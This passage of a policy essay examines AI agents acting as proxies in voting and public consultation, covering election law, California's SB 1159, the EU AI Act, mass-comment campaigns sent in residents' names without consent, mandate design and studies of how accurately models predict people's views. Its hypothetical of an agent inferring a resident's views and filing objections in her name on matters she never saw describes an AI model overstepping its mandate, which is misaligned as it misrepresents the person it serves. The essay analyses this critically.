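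Known abuse of proxy voting is rare in the Netherlands. A ministerial answer in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette, records thirteen reports of people soliciting proxies between 1998 and 2015 that led to an investigation, and one prosecution after the 2022 municipal elections. The minister saw no sign that the practice was common. That may be right, but people pressured into giving away their vote have little reason to go to the police.

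Software would change these risks without removing them. A software proxy would not be involved in the voter's family disputes, and it could keep her instruction on file. But it would also let a single company gather far more votes than anyone in Gorinchem could. And the secret ballot is meant to prevent any record that proves how she voted.

### Help in the voting booth

Some people can choose a candidate but cannot mark a ballot alone. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, states should let such voters have help, at their request, from a person they choose. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 Covenant, adds that this help must be independent. The Venice Commission also accepts assistance, provided voting remains individual. In the United States, the Voting Rights Act lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read or write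 choose any helper except their employer or union.

Dutch law long denied help in the voting booth to people with an intellectual disability, Alzheimer's disease or trouble reading, although a right to such help for other voters dates from 1896, according to a bill in the papers of the Eerste Kamer (2025). The excluded voters could try alone and risk spoiling the ballot or choosing the wrong candidate, or they could appoint a proxy. The rule was meant to protect their independence, but it pushed people who only needed someone to point to the right name into giving up more of it by letting a proxy cast the whole vote.

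The bill would let polling staff help these voters. The minister expected more undue influence if an acquaintance came into the booth instead. The speaker who had attacked proxies was not persuaded and, according to the record of the Eerste Kamer, pointed out that anyone intent on coercion can demand a photo of the completed ballot or watch by video call.

In France, people under guardianship regained the vote in 2019. They can appoint a proxy, but not their professional guardian or the staff of the home where they live, because of the conflict of interest. According to the Ministère de l'Intérieur, a breach can bring two years in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros. The same conflict would arise if a care home chose and configured its residents' AI agents.

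Voter assistance is the part of election law with the most room for software. Accessible voting machines already read ballots aloud and mark voters' choices. A language model could also assist by explaining a ballot measure in simpler words, as long as the voter still decides. If the model picks the candidate, it becomes the voter's proxy. This boundary may be hard to find when the voter has dementia, because a helper who rephrases a question can end up supplying the answer.

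### Does the US Constitution require a human voter?

Kevin Frazier, in *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, imagines an American state that introduces "VoteGPT". It builds a clone of each voter, called CivicU, from her social media, tax returns and streaming accounts, and offers to fill in her ballot. Turnout reaches nearly 90 percent, and the clones cast about a third of the votes. A losing candidate for the House of Representatives sues.

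The state can point out that the Constitution gives states power over the manner of elections, that no federal law bans AI agents from voting, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The candidate replies that the founders would not have tolerated a vote in which the voter took no active part, and that the United States has never adopted proxy voting as Britain has. VoteGPT's developers claim that CivicU and the voter are the same, so using it is like searching Google for advice.

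Frazier, a law professor, sides with the candidate. He reads the Constitution as prohibiting officials from counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast, though his short opinion piece cites no clause or court decision to support this. A court might find a basis in the provision that "the People of the several States" choose the members of the House, but that phrase does not settle whether the people may choose through an agent.

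His hypothetical still shows which argument is weakest. A voter who searches for advice and then marks a ballot still casts the vote, whereas CivicU's users have at most agreed earlier to let a program cast it. The colonial precedent is more awkward for Frazier, but it concerns human proxies, who could answer in court for what they did. An American state would probably never reach the constitutional question, because it would first have to rewrite its own rules on who may mark and return a ballot.

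### Legislators who vote as they are told

Legislators already vote on behalf of other people, and some parliaments let them have a colleague cast that vote. The British House of Commons introduced proxy voting in 2019 for members with new babies and later extended it to serious illness. During the pandemic it opened the scheme to nearly all members, and one government whip cast votes on behalf of more than 300 colleagues. The US House of Representatives allowed proxies from 2020 until early 2023. One member could vote for up to ten others and had to follow each one's exact instructions.

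Both schemes kept the vote among elected members. In the American one, the proxy had no discretion, so the role was almost mechanical, yet the House still required a colleague to announce and cast the vote. France is stricter. Under Article 27 of its constitution, a member's vote is personal, parliament can permit delegation only in exceptional cases, and nobody may hold more than one colleague's vote.

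The same article declares every binding mandate void, so no one can legally oblige a legislator to vote a certain way. This rule is called the free mandate. Germany's Basic Law similarly frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions, and members of the Dutch parliament vote without a binding mandate. If a candidate promises to vote against a new road and then votes for it, her voters can complain or elect someone else, but they cannot ask a court to cancel the vote or enforce the promise.

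A legislator with a free mandate may still choose to follow instructions. Demoex, a small party in Vallentuna, near Stockholm, held one seat on the municipal council from 2002 to 2014. It put the council's business to an online vote, and its councillor promised to vote with the majority. The promise bound her politically, though no court could have enforced it, and it was clear enough for anyone to see whether she had kept it.

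Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood as "AI Steve" in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. His AI persona, built on a language model, would talk to residents at any hour and turn their suggestions into policies, which a panel of local "validators" would score. Endacott promised to attend parliament and vote as the validators directed. He received 179 votes and was not elected, so whether the system could keep up with a parliamentary timetable was never tested.

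Despite the name on the ballot, Endacott was legally the candidate, and he would have held the seat and its responsibilities. The political position was less clear, because the residents who signed up would have instructed him, while he would have represented everyone in the constituency, including those who disliked the idea.

Neither project gave each citizen an AI proxy. Demoex counted votes that people cast themselves, and AI Steve combined many conversations into one platform. But a legislator could let thousands of personal agents vote on every bill and then follow the result. In most democracies this would already be lawful, because the only vote with legal effect would still be the legislator's own. It is probably the quickest lawful way to get something like Hidalgo's augmented democracy, but it depends entirely on the legislator's willingness to keep her word even when she strongly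 disagrees with the result.

### Comments, hearings and records in California

Unlike voters in a polling booth, people making public comments often rely on others. They sign form letters, hire lawyers and ask neighbours to speak for them. California's SB 1159 departs from this practice. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill in February 2026 after AI-assisted campaigns had sent air regulators comments in the names of residents who said they never wrote them. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and under the usual rule for California bills it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

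The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven laws, covering requests for government records, requests for legislative records, meetings of state bodies, meetings of local bodies, state rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and coastal planning. In each law, "person" and similar terms for those who may engage with government exclude "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital". An AI agent therefore cannot request a document or address a city council in its own right.

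No agency had ever let one do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 23 June, noted this and found it "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The definition may have more effect on agents that represent someone. Under existing law, as the committee summarizes it, an interested person or a "duly authorized representative" may submit written arguments in rulemaking without a public hearing. The new definition extends to all similar terms, so software presumably cannot fill that role, though a human still can.

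The legislature gives two reasons, and the second is more convincing. The first, set out in the act's findings, is that public participation laws presuppose participants with consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgement and membership in the political community. But corporations have no consciousness either, and several of the same laws expressly count them as persons. The legislature tries to accommodate this in the findings by referring to "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation". The second reason is that software can file thousands or millions of requests and comments, which will leave the officials who have to process them less time for everyone else.

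#### What the June amendments changed

In March, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) examined a version of the bill that had no exception for people who use AI themselves. In June, the Assembly committee proposed three changes, all of which reached the final law in some form.

The most important exception is for a person's own use. The law does not prohibit anyone from using AI, autonomous agents or robots to "facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities. The volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

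The committee also proposed a ban on false representation, which became a new section of the Government Code. Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The enacted text uses "shall not" where the committee's draft used "unlawful". The section sets no penalty of its own and names no enforcer. It fills a gap in California's existing law on deceptive bots, which covers commercial sales and votes in elections but not public comments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

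The remaining amendment changed what agencies may use to determine whether AI is present, from an "artificial intelligence detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". California's AI Transparency Act requires large developers to provide these tools, which, according to the committee, identify AI-generated audio, images and video. They might detect a synthetic face at a video hearing, but most public comments are text.

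Suppose the nurse lives in California. If her agent drafts a comment on street lighting and she sends it, the exception plainly protects her. She is probably also protected if she tells the agent to submit the comment and never reads the final wording, since she set out to engage and the agent helped. Her protection is less certain if she gives the agent a standing instruction and it comments in her name on a consultation she has never heard of. A sceptical official could say that the agent replaced her engagement instead of facilitating it. The ban on false representation might then apply, but only if she or the company knew that the impression was false. An avatar that attended a hearing as if it were her would be a much clearer violation.

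The volume limit applies to "the person's own engagement", so a nurse whose agent comments on every item of every agenda would probably exceed it. A company that submitted one comment for each of 50,000 real clients might not, although it would burden the agency far more. The text gives no number for ordinary participation, so agencies and eventually courts will have to set one.

#### The objections

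Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that the bill gave officials no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. Advocacy groups legitimately send thousands of similar emails, and distinguishing these from fraud would probably require investigating who sent them. The state's open meetings law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address, but a city that checks whether commenters are human may end up identifying them.

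The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a person to be an AI and then ignore her records request or leave her comment out of the record. It also gave the example of a researcher who uses an AI tool to ask many agencies about the same practice. The coalition and Oakland Privacy both thought agencies could already manage excessive requests, because the Public Records Act lets them work with requesters to narrow overbroad ones. Oakland Privacy compared the problem to the "City Hall gadflies" who have tried clerks' patience for years.

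These objections were to the bill before its June amendments, and the exception for a person's own use partly addresses them. It gives someone with a disability a provision to cite, and it protects a journalist who drafts one request with a chatbot. It helps the researcher who contacts many agencies less, because she may send far more requests than an ordinary resident. The exception also doesn't settle who decides whether a comment came from a machine. The act gives a resident no procedure to contest such a finding about her comment, so she could have to prove that she exists.

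The comparison with gadflies understates the change, because a gadfly has to turn up and one person can only do that so often. The groups are right that fraud in bulk comments is old, but an agency's existing tools for records requests do not help it judge 20,000 emails about a proposed rule.

The California governor's press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), says the new rule makes clear that comments at local meetings must come from real people, "not AI bots". Residents could easily read that as a ban on using AI at all, which the legislature took care to avoid.

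### The EU's rule on influencing voters

While California's law concerns who may participate, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the product. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the act's requirements before selling it.

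Whether an AI proxy falls under the entry depends on its intended purpose. A program that tells the nurse which party suits her and urges her to vote for it seems to be covered. The provider could argue that the program only informs her, as a printed voting guide does, but that argument is weaker the more the program recommends rather than explains. If a member state ever let software cast the ballot, the software would affect the outcome directly, and it would be hard to argue that it was not meant to.

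A proxy seems unlikely to qualify for either of the act's two exceptions. The entry excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, but a proxy talks to its voter. A separate exemption covers systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. It doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and a proxy that builds up a memory of someone's political preferences is almost certainly profiling them.

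The 2024 text set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to 2 December 2027.

The entry covers only elections and referendums. If the nurse's city were in Europe and merely asked residents for their opinions on its budget, her proxy would probably fall outside the entry, however strongly it influenced her. A binding vote on the same projects would be closer to a referendum, but whether the entry would cover it is open to dispute.

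## What counts as consent to a proxy

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules meant to move homes from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, all through CiviClick, a Washington company that organises mass messages to officials and advertises itself as AI-powered. Nobody has established how many of the people named on those comments had agreed to send them.

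### Two campaigns in California

The agency's staff had reasons to be suspicious. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all said they had sent nothing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

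Seven of the nine people who answered denied sending a letter, but nine people are too few to represent 20,000, and people who find a letter they didn't send in their name have more reason to reply than people who sent one. Others may have clicked through a form and forgotten it. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that CiviClick's chief executive says the firm approached more than half a million people. That is about one message for every 25 people approached, so the volume alone does not prove forgery.

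CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. It says its AI helps real people personalise their messages, for instance by asking how a tax increase would affect their budget and then writing the email. The nurse's proxy does much the same when it drafts her opinion. The chief executive also told Takemura that the firm did not use AI in this campaign. Headlines suggested otherwise, but nobody has shown that it did. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. The consultant who hired CiviClick claimed they did, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

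A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area left better evidence. An industry group called the Common Sense Coalition used a platform named Speak4 to email members of the regional air board about pollution rules. A watchdog obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten were sent in people's names without their consent. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his email "forged". The other 75 may be genuine. The coalition says this campaign did not use AI either, and its denial led to a correction in Nichols's *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*.

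Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the air district's staff recommended delaying its water heater rule by a year. By November the rule was still moving forward, according to the Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026).

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, when Takemura reported, and nobody seems to have announced one since. Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board, concedes that the law on using someone's name this way may be too unclear for a prosecution. But New York's attorney general fined companies that had impersonated millions of people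 in 2017 comments to a federal agency on internet regulation. Around 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. California's SB 1159 now forbids knowingly using AI to fake human participation, but if both denials are true, it would not have covered either campaign.

### The conditions of consent

A proxy represents someone only if that person has consented. Otherwise, it is impersonating them. The South Coast staff could not tell which comments were forged, which had been forgotten by their senders, and which people had meant to send, because nothing attached to a comment showed what its sender had agreed to. A proxy avoids this problem only if the agreement behind it meets five conditions.

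Valid consent requires verifying that the represented person exists and appointed this agent. This stops a company from inventing residents or using real residents' names without permission. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports suggestions that agencies ask commenters for a ZIP code, but anyone with a mailing list can supply one. The South Coast agency is considering human verification for every submission, which would show that a person submitted the comment but not that it was the person named.

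The city could run a better check by writing to an address that the resident gave it herself and counting the proxy's submission only once she confirms the appointment. The South Coast staff did something similar after the vote, and hardly anyone answered. Checking before the vote would lose some genuine comments from people who ignore the message. The city would also hold a list of who uses a proxy, although it could check identities first and then publish the comments without names.

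Federal agencies in the United States do not have to verify commenters. The federal statute does not govern a California air district, so O'Reilly cannot be quite right that CiviClick exploited this gap. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2024 would require proof that each electronic comment to a federal agency comes from a real person. That proof would not by itself show that the person had agreed to the comment's contents.

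She also has to know which system acts for her and who runs and funds it. Otherwise an interested party can recruit her without her noticing. The "Common Sense Coalition", whose name suggests a residents' group, is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron. A resident worried about the price of a new water heater might still sign the coalition's letter if she knew that, or she might want to write her own. Even reporters can have trouble tracing the money. Green found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the Chronicle had already exposed the emails by then, so the payment is little evidence of who funded them.

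A person's agreement to a proxy has to name the decisions and the acts it covers. Someone who tells a campaign that she is worried about heating bills has not opposed a particular rule, and she may like the rule once she hears about its health benefits. If the agreement doesn't have to name the decisions, a company can collect a vague complaint and use it for whatever its client needs. The agreement has to name the acts because a person may want software to send her opinion but not to bargain for her.

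A person must be able to refuse a proxy without losing anything except the proxy's own service, which cannot be provided without a mandate. This condition fails if a landlord makes an agent part of the app through which tenants pay rent, or if a city closes its paper form and leaves the agent as the only convenient way to comment. People who agree under those conditions may only want to pay their rent or submit a comment, so their agreement does not show that they want the agent to represent them.

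Finally, she has to agree again when the model or the stakes change. A new model can produce a different conclusion from the same stored memory, and a consultation can become a binding vote after she has signed up. Asking her at every software update would be excessive, so the company could run the new model on decisions she has already approved and ask again if the results differ. It should always ask again when a decision changes from advisory to binding.

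Three of these conditions overlap with a definition from economics. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a study of AI agents that operate people's accounts on online platforms, defines a delegation right as authority that is revocable, limited in scope, specific to how someone exercises an existing entitlement, and identity-preserving, meaning that the agent acts as the user's representative rather than becoming a new account holder. Under this definition, an agent can only change how the nurse uses rights she already has.

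Their model also bears on who should do the checking. If a platform can refuse agents at will, users and developers invest too little in making them work, since the platform can shut them out afterwards. If users can send any agent they like, developers spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer certification, under which the platform must admit agents that meet published requirements, such as explicit authorisation and auditability, and may refuse the rest. Their simulations only illustrate the model, and a city differs from a shop, but the choice is similar. A clerk with full discretion could turn away the proxies of residents the clerk finds difficult. Without any discretion, the clerk would have to accept 20,000 comments solely on CiviClick's assurance.

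### Two mandates for one consultation

Suppose the nurse wants a proxy for her city's budget consultation. The company might offer her this:

> By creating an account, you authorise us and our partners to represent your views to public bodies and to take any action we consider helpful. We may change our software and these terms at any time. If you continue to use the service, you agree to the changes.

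It could offer her this instead (the company and the model are invented):

> The city has confirmed that I live here. I authorise the agent that Northside Civic runs on its model 4.1 to act for me in the city's budget consultation from 1 to 21 March. The city will treat the result as advice. I pay for the agent myself. The agent may send one opinion of up to 300 words, divide my 100 points among the four projects and rank compromise plans. It may not take part in anything else, or claim that I have read a text I have not seen. It must ask me before it gives street lighting fewer than 40 points or gives up library hours. If I do not answer within two days, it leaves my position as it is. If I refuse this mandate, I can still read the project descriptions here and send my own comment. The mandate ends on 21 March, or earlier if I cancel it, Northside changes the model or the city makes the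 result binding.

A court might well hold her to the shorter text as a contract with the company, which would settle a dispute between them. But the contract would give the city no reason to believe that she supports street lighting, since the same words would also allow a partner she cannot name to object on her behalf to a gas rule she has never heard of.

People are more likely to skip the longer text. A city could reduce this problem by writing one standard mandate, so that residents only had to check the dates, the limits and the company's name. But a better test of understanding would be to show the nurse, before she agrees, the opinion and points the agent would send based on her interview, because she can judge 50 points for lighting much more easily than a paragraph about authorisation.

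### When the agent chooses what to join

Some agents look for decisions to take part in. The schedule on Habermolt works this way, and Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review. A single permission given at the start is weak support for the agent's later actions, because the person gave it before the decisions existed and could not weigh them.

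Inference causes more trouble than volume. The nurse told her proxy that the road by the school was too dark. The proxy might infer that she worries about safety at night, find a consultation on a hostel for homeless people two streets away, and object to it in her name. Each step is reasonable, but she might be appalled by the result. She cannot stop the objection because she does not know that the consultation is open. A company that sells its influence by the number of comments also has a strong incentive to let the proxy find more to comment on.

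Errors also add up. If an agent acts for someone 200 times a year and she would disown only 2 per cent of those actions, it will put four false statements of her opinion on record each year.

The alternative is graded permission, in which the agent's freedom depends on how sure it is of her view and how much a mistake would matter. Schneier and Sanders's proxy, which asks when it is unsure, covers only the first half of this. An agent can be fairly sure and still have good reason to ask. A fuller design might have four levels:

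| What the agent does | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts and records it | Her instructions cover the act and she can easily reverse it | Moves two points from the playground to lighting |
| Tells her, waits a day, then acts | It infers her view from something closely related that she said | Replies to a neighbour who wants dimmer street lamps |
| Asks, and does nothing until she answers | It is unsure, the act goes against a stated wish, or the decision is new | Gives up library hours, or joins the hostel consultation |
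| Never acts | She or the law has ruled it out | Casts a vote in an election |

The agent should ask her before acting when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that she would object, *L* is the harm if the agent acts wrongly, and *c* is the nuisance of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm. If misplacing a few points would do 5 units, the agent should ask when the chance of an objection is above 20 per cent. If wrongly giving up library hours would do 50 units, it should ask when the chance is above 2 per cent.

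But *p* is the agent's own estimate. An agent that has misunderstood her will often be confident, so it will fail to ask when she most needs it to. Some acts should therefore require her approval whatever the estimate, including the first time the agent acts on a new subject. The company also has a reason to make the agent ask too rarely, because users abandon apps that pester them. And a nurse who gets six requests during a shift will start approving them unread, as people do with cookie notices. She would probably give more thought to a weekly list of consultations, with everything unticked, than to a stream of alerts.

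At the second level, her silence counts as permission. This is defensible because she agreed to that rule beforehand for a narrow set of acts, and because the agent has told her what it is about to do. At the third level, if she doesn't answer, the agent must take no part in the decision, even if the deadline passes and her view goes unheard.

### Political opinions in data protection law

A company that runs a proxy has to keep a record of someone's political opinions. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions, along with data on health, religion and a few other subjects, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from data that are not themselves sensitive. A prediction of how the nurse would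 vote on a library tax is therefore very probably covered, though a note that she likes the library might not be.

For a private company offering a proxy, the natural exception is explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. "Improving your experience" would not be specific enough. Ordinary consent under the GDPR already requires a clear affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signed form or a sentence about political opinions that the user confirms.

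Article 7 adds four rules. The company must be able to prove that the person consented. It must make the request in plain language, separate from other matters. It must let her withdraw at any time, as easily as she agreed, though withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful. In judging whether consent was free, courts must give great weight to whether the company made a service depend on processing that the service did not need. A proxy needs the nurse's views on lighting to speak about lighting, but the company does not need to sell those views to a campaign or train next year's model on them to provide that service, so it should ask about those uses separately and accept a refusal.

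California did not require CiviClick to prove that people had consented. If the firm's campaign had targeted Europeans and relied on their consent, it would have needed a record of consent for every name, and a regulator could have demanded to see those records. The South Coast staff instead had to write to 172 people and rely on them to reply.

Consent is a weaker legal basis when a city runs the proxy itself. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, cast doubt on whether people can freely consent when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. A city might do better to rely on another exception in Article 9, which covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. It could then lawfully hold the nurse's opinions without her consent, but it would still have no authority to express them for her. Conversely, she can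 agree to every use of her data without authorising the comment on the hostel. Data protection consent allows a company to know her views, but the company needs a mandate to speak for her, and it should not use a single "I agree" button to obtain both.

The file also contains information about other people. If the nurse mentions in her interview that her sister votes Green, the company now holds the political opinion of someone who has not consented. The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the tools they use. It is safest for the agent to leave the sister out of its memory.

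### People who never agreed

Some proposals require no consent and assign a software proxy to people who did not take part or could not ask for one.

The argument for having proxies vote for abstainers is about fairness. In the 2025 model of repeated voting, agents that voted for absent members restored most of the balance lost to low turnout. A city that counts only those who turn up gives too much weight to people with free evenings, and the nurse who missed the meeting may still have had an opinion. If a stand-in could predict her vote accurately, leaving her out might seem to distort the result more than counting the prediction would.

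People who stay silent have not authorised a proxy to speak for them, and their silence is often a deliberate choice. Some abstain because they dislike every option, think the decision belongs to those it affects, or do not want their views on file. Others abstain as a tactic. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, so opponents of repeal often urge people to stay at home. If an AI proxy voted against repeal on behalf of those who stayed at home for this reason, its vote could help meet the quorum and so help the repeal pass.

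A resident who would agree to a proxy if asked has not consented to one, so defenders cannot rely on the claim that most absent residents would agree. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but only because waiting could kill them. A city has weeks to ask the nurse whether she wants a proxy. If she does not reply, it can publish the stand-ins' result beside the real count as an estimate of what absent residents think. Officials would then get the information without attributing votes to residents who did not cast them.

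Children have a stronger claim, since they cannot choose to turn up. They will live longest with decisions about schools or the climate, but they cannot vote. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes for their children. Schneier and Sanders would have AI speak for children, which might separate the child's interests from the parents' politics. Older children could give something close to a real mandate. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives any child who can form views the right to express them in matters affecting her. A fourteen-year-old could do the interview, correct the draft and send an agent to a consultation about the playground, if she and a parent both agreed.

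Nobody can interview very young children about their views, so an agent for a two-year-old would express an adult theory of what two-year-olds need, chosen by whoever wrote its instructions. The theory might be good, and cities could reasonably want to hear it, just as many governments appoint a children's commissioner to argue for the young. But ten thousand such agents would present the same theory as ten thousand opinions, whereas a commissioner speaks as a single named official.

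The hardest cases concern adults who have lost the capacity to decide. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia voted for the same party for fifty years and often wrote to her council about buses. An agent trained on her letters might represent her better than anyone else could, and without it she would have no part in public life. The UN committee that monitors the disability rights convention gives some support for using such an agent. It said in 2014 that when a person's wishes remain unclear after serious efforts to establish them, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's interests.

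In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others make many decisions for such a person, including decisions about money and medical treatment, but it expressly excludes voting in elections and referendums. That exclusion seems right, because she cannot tell anyone that the agent misrepresents her views, and her letters about buses do not show what she would have thought of a party that has changed since she wrote them.

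She could have authorised an agent herself while she was still able to. This would be real consent, which neither the abstainer nor the infant has given, and it might be enough for some time for consultations about her care home or bus route. But she could never renew it. When the model changed, or the council asked about something new, the agent would have nobody to ask, and under a mandate like the nurse's it would have to stop.

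## How a proxy learns a person's views and how accurate it is

A proxy can keep to its mandate only if it can infer the represented person's views on questions she has never been asked. The nurse has told her proxy that she wants light on the road by the school. If the city next consults residents about parking charges, the proxy has to infer her position from what she has said about the road, the library and anything else.

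### From an interview to a position

Developers can build a proxy from four main kinds of data. Demographic facts such as age, income and party are cheap to collect. Past choices show what a person preferred when she had to pick, and surveys put the same questions to everyone. Interviews take longest, but they let people raise topics that a questionnaire would leave out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer asked about their life stories and then about current issues, generating follow-up questions during the conversation.

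The software then has to store what the person said. It can keep the whole transcript and include it with every new question to the language model. On Habermolt, as Low and colleagues describe it, the agent selects what to record, so it may leave out a remark that seems trivial at the time but matters later. When Park and colleagues condensed their transcripts to bullet points, the share of answers that the model predicted correctly fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on example answers. These usually come from many people, so fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which answers tend to go together, and the model still gets the facts about the nurse from her own record.

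When a new question arrives, the program gives the model that record and tells it to answer as this person would. Sometimes the record already contains the answer. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews stated the answer to about one test question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the model must rely mostly on what people in general, or people similar to this person, tend to think.

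Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, put this into a formula. On average, the position that the proxy expresses is

*λθ* + (1 − *λ*)*μ*

where *θ* is the person's true position, *μ* is the model's starting guess about people in general, and *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount she reveals. Suppose the nurse would give lighting 50 points, the model's starting guess is 25, and *λ* is 0.6. Her proxy will then give lighting 40. The formula is an assumption of their theory, but it explains why a proxy serves some people better than others for the same effort. A resident whose views are close to the model's guess can say almost nothing and be represented well, while one with unusual views has to talk for much longer.

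A proxy can also decline to answer. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins of paid survey-takers answered only when the model's confidence was above 75 per cent. The researchers set this threshold by trial, at roughly the point where the twins stayed accurate and still answered enough questions to be useful.

### The same answers or the same outcome

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a digital clone as a program that says what the person would have said in every situation. The paper argues that this standard is too strong for a proxy because much of what people say has no effect on the decision. If the nurse would have written "kids" and her proxy writes "children", the decision stays the same. The paper argues that the standard is also too weak, because a discussion has several rounds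 and small differences in the first can grow by the last.

They propose a different target, in which a faithful representative produces the collective outcome that the person's own participation would have produced. Formally, let *π\** be the way the participants really behave and *π̃* the way the group behaves once proxies replace some or all of them. A decision mechanism *τ*, such as a vote or a mediated discussion, turns behaviour into an outcome *ω*, and a function *Q* scores that outcome for each participant. The measure of misrepresentation is

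max over *τ* and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*) under *π\**], E[*Q*(*ω*) under *π̃*] )

where E is the expected value and *L* measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. If the result is zero, the participants can expect to do exactly as well with proxies as without them under every mechanism considered.

The experiment used records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, they had written opinions on a political question, read a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator, criticised it, and received a revised version. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write only the criticisms. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, which was given his opinion, wrote that it agreed with the draft and added that the tax "should not be so severe as to make people leave". The smaller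 one wrote that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well. The revised statements scored little or no worse when trained models wrote the criticisms for one participant or for the whole group. The scores came from another model that predicts how much people will agree with a statement, so no human judged the results.

When only one person was replaced, even a small untrained model made little difference to the final statement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. A proxy judged by outcomes can therefore pass however badly it represents someone, if her views don't affect the result. In a vote among 10,000 residents, a single proxy that voted at random would almost never change the result. Two proxies can also make opposite mistakes that cancel out, so that the city reaches the right decision even though two residents' votes were recorded wrongly. A city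 could reasonably judge all its proxies together by the outcome, but the nurse also needs hers to match her own answers. Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives for simulation and do not advocate using them in place of people who can be held accountable.

### Predicting votes in Brazil and Switzerland

The best-known early test is a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then tested how well the models predicted the choices of the other half. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. LLaMA-2 was right 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon were right 69 or 70 per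 cent of the time.

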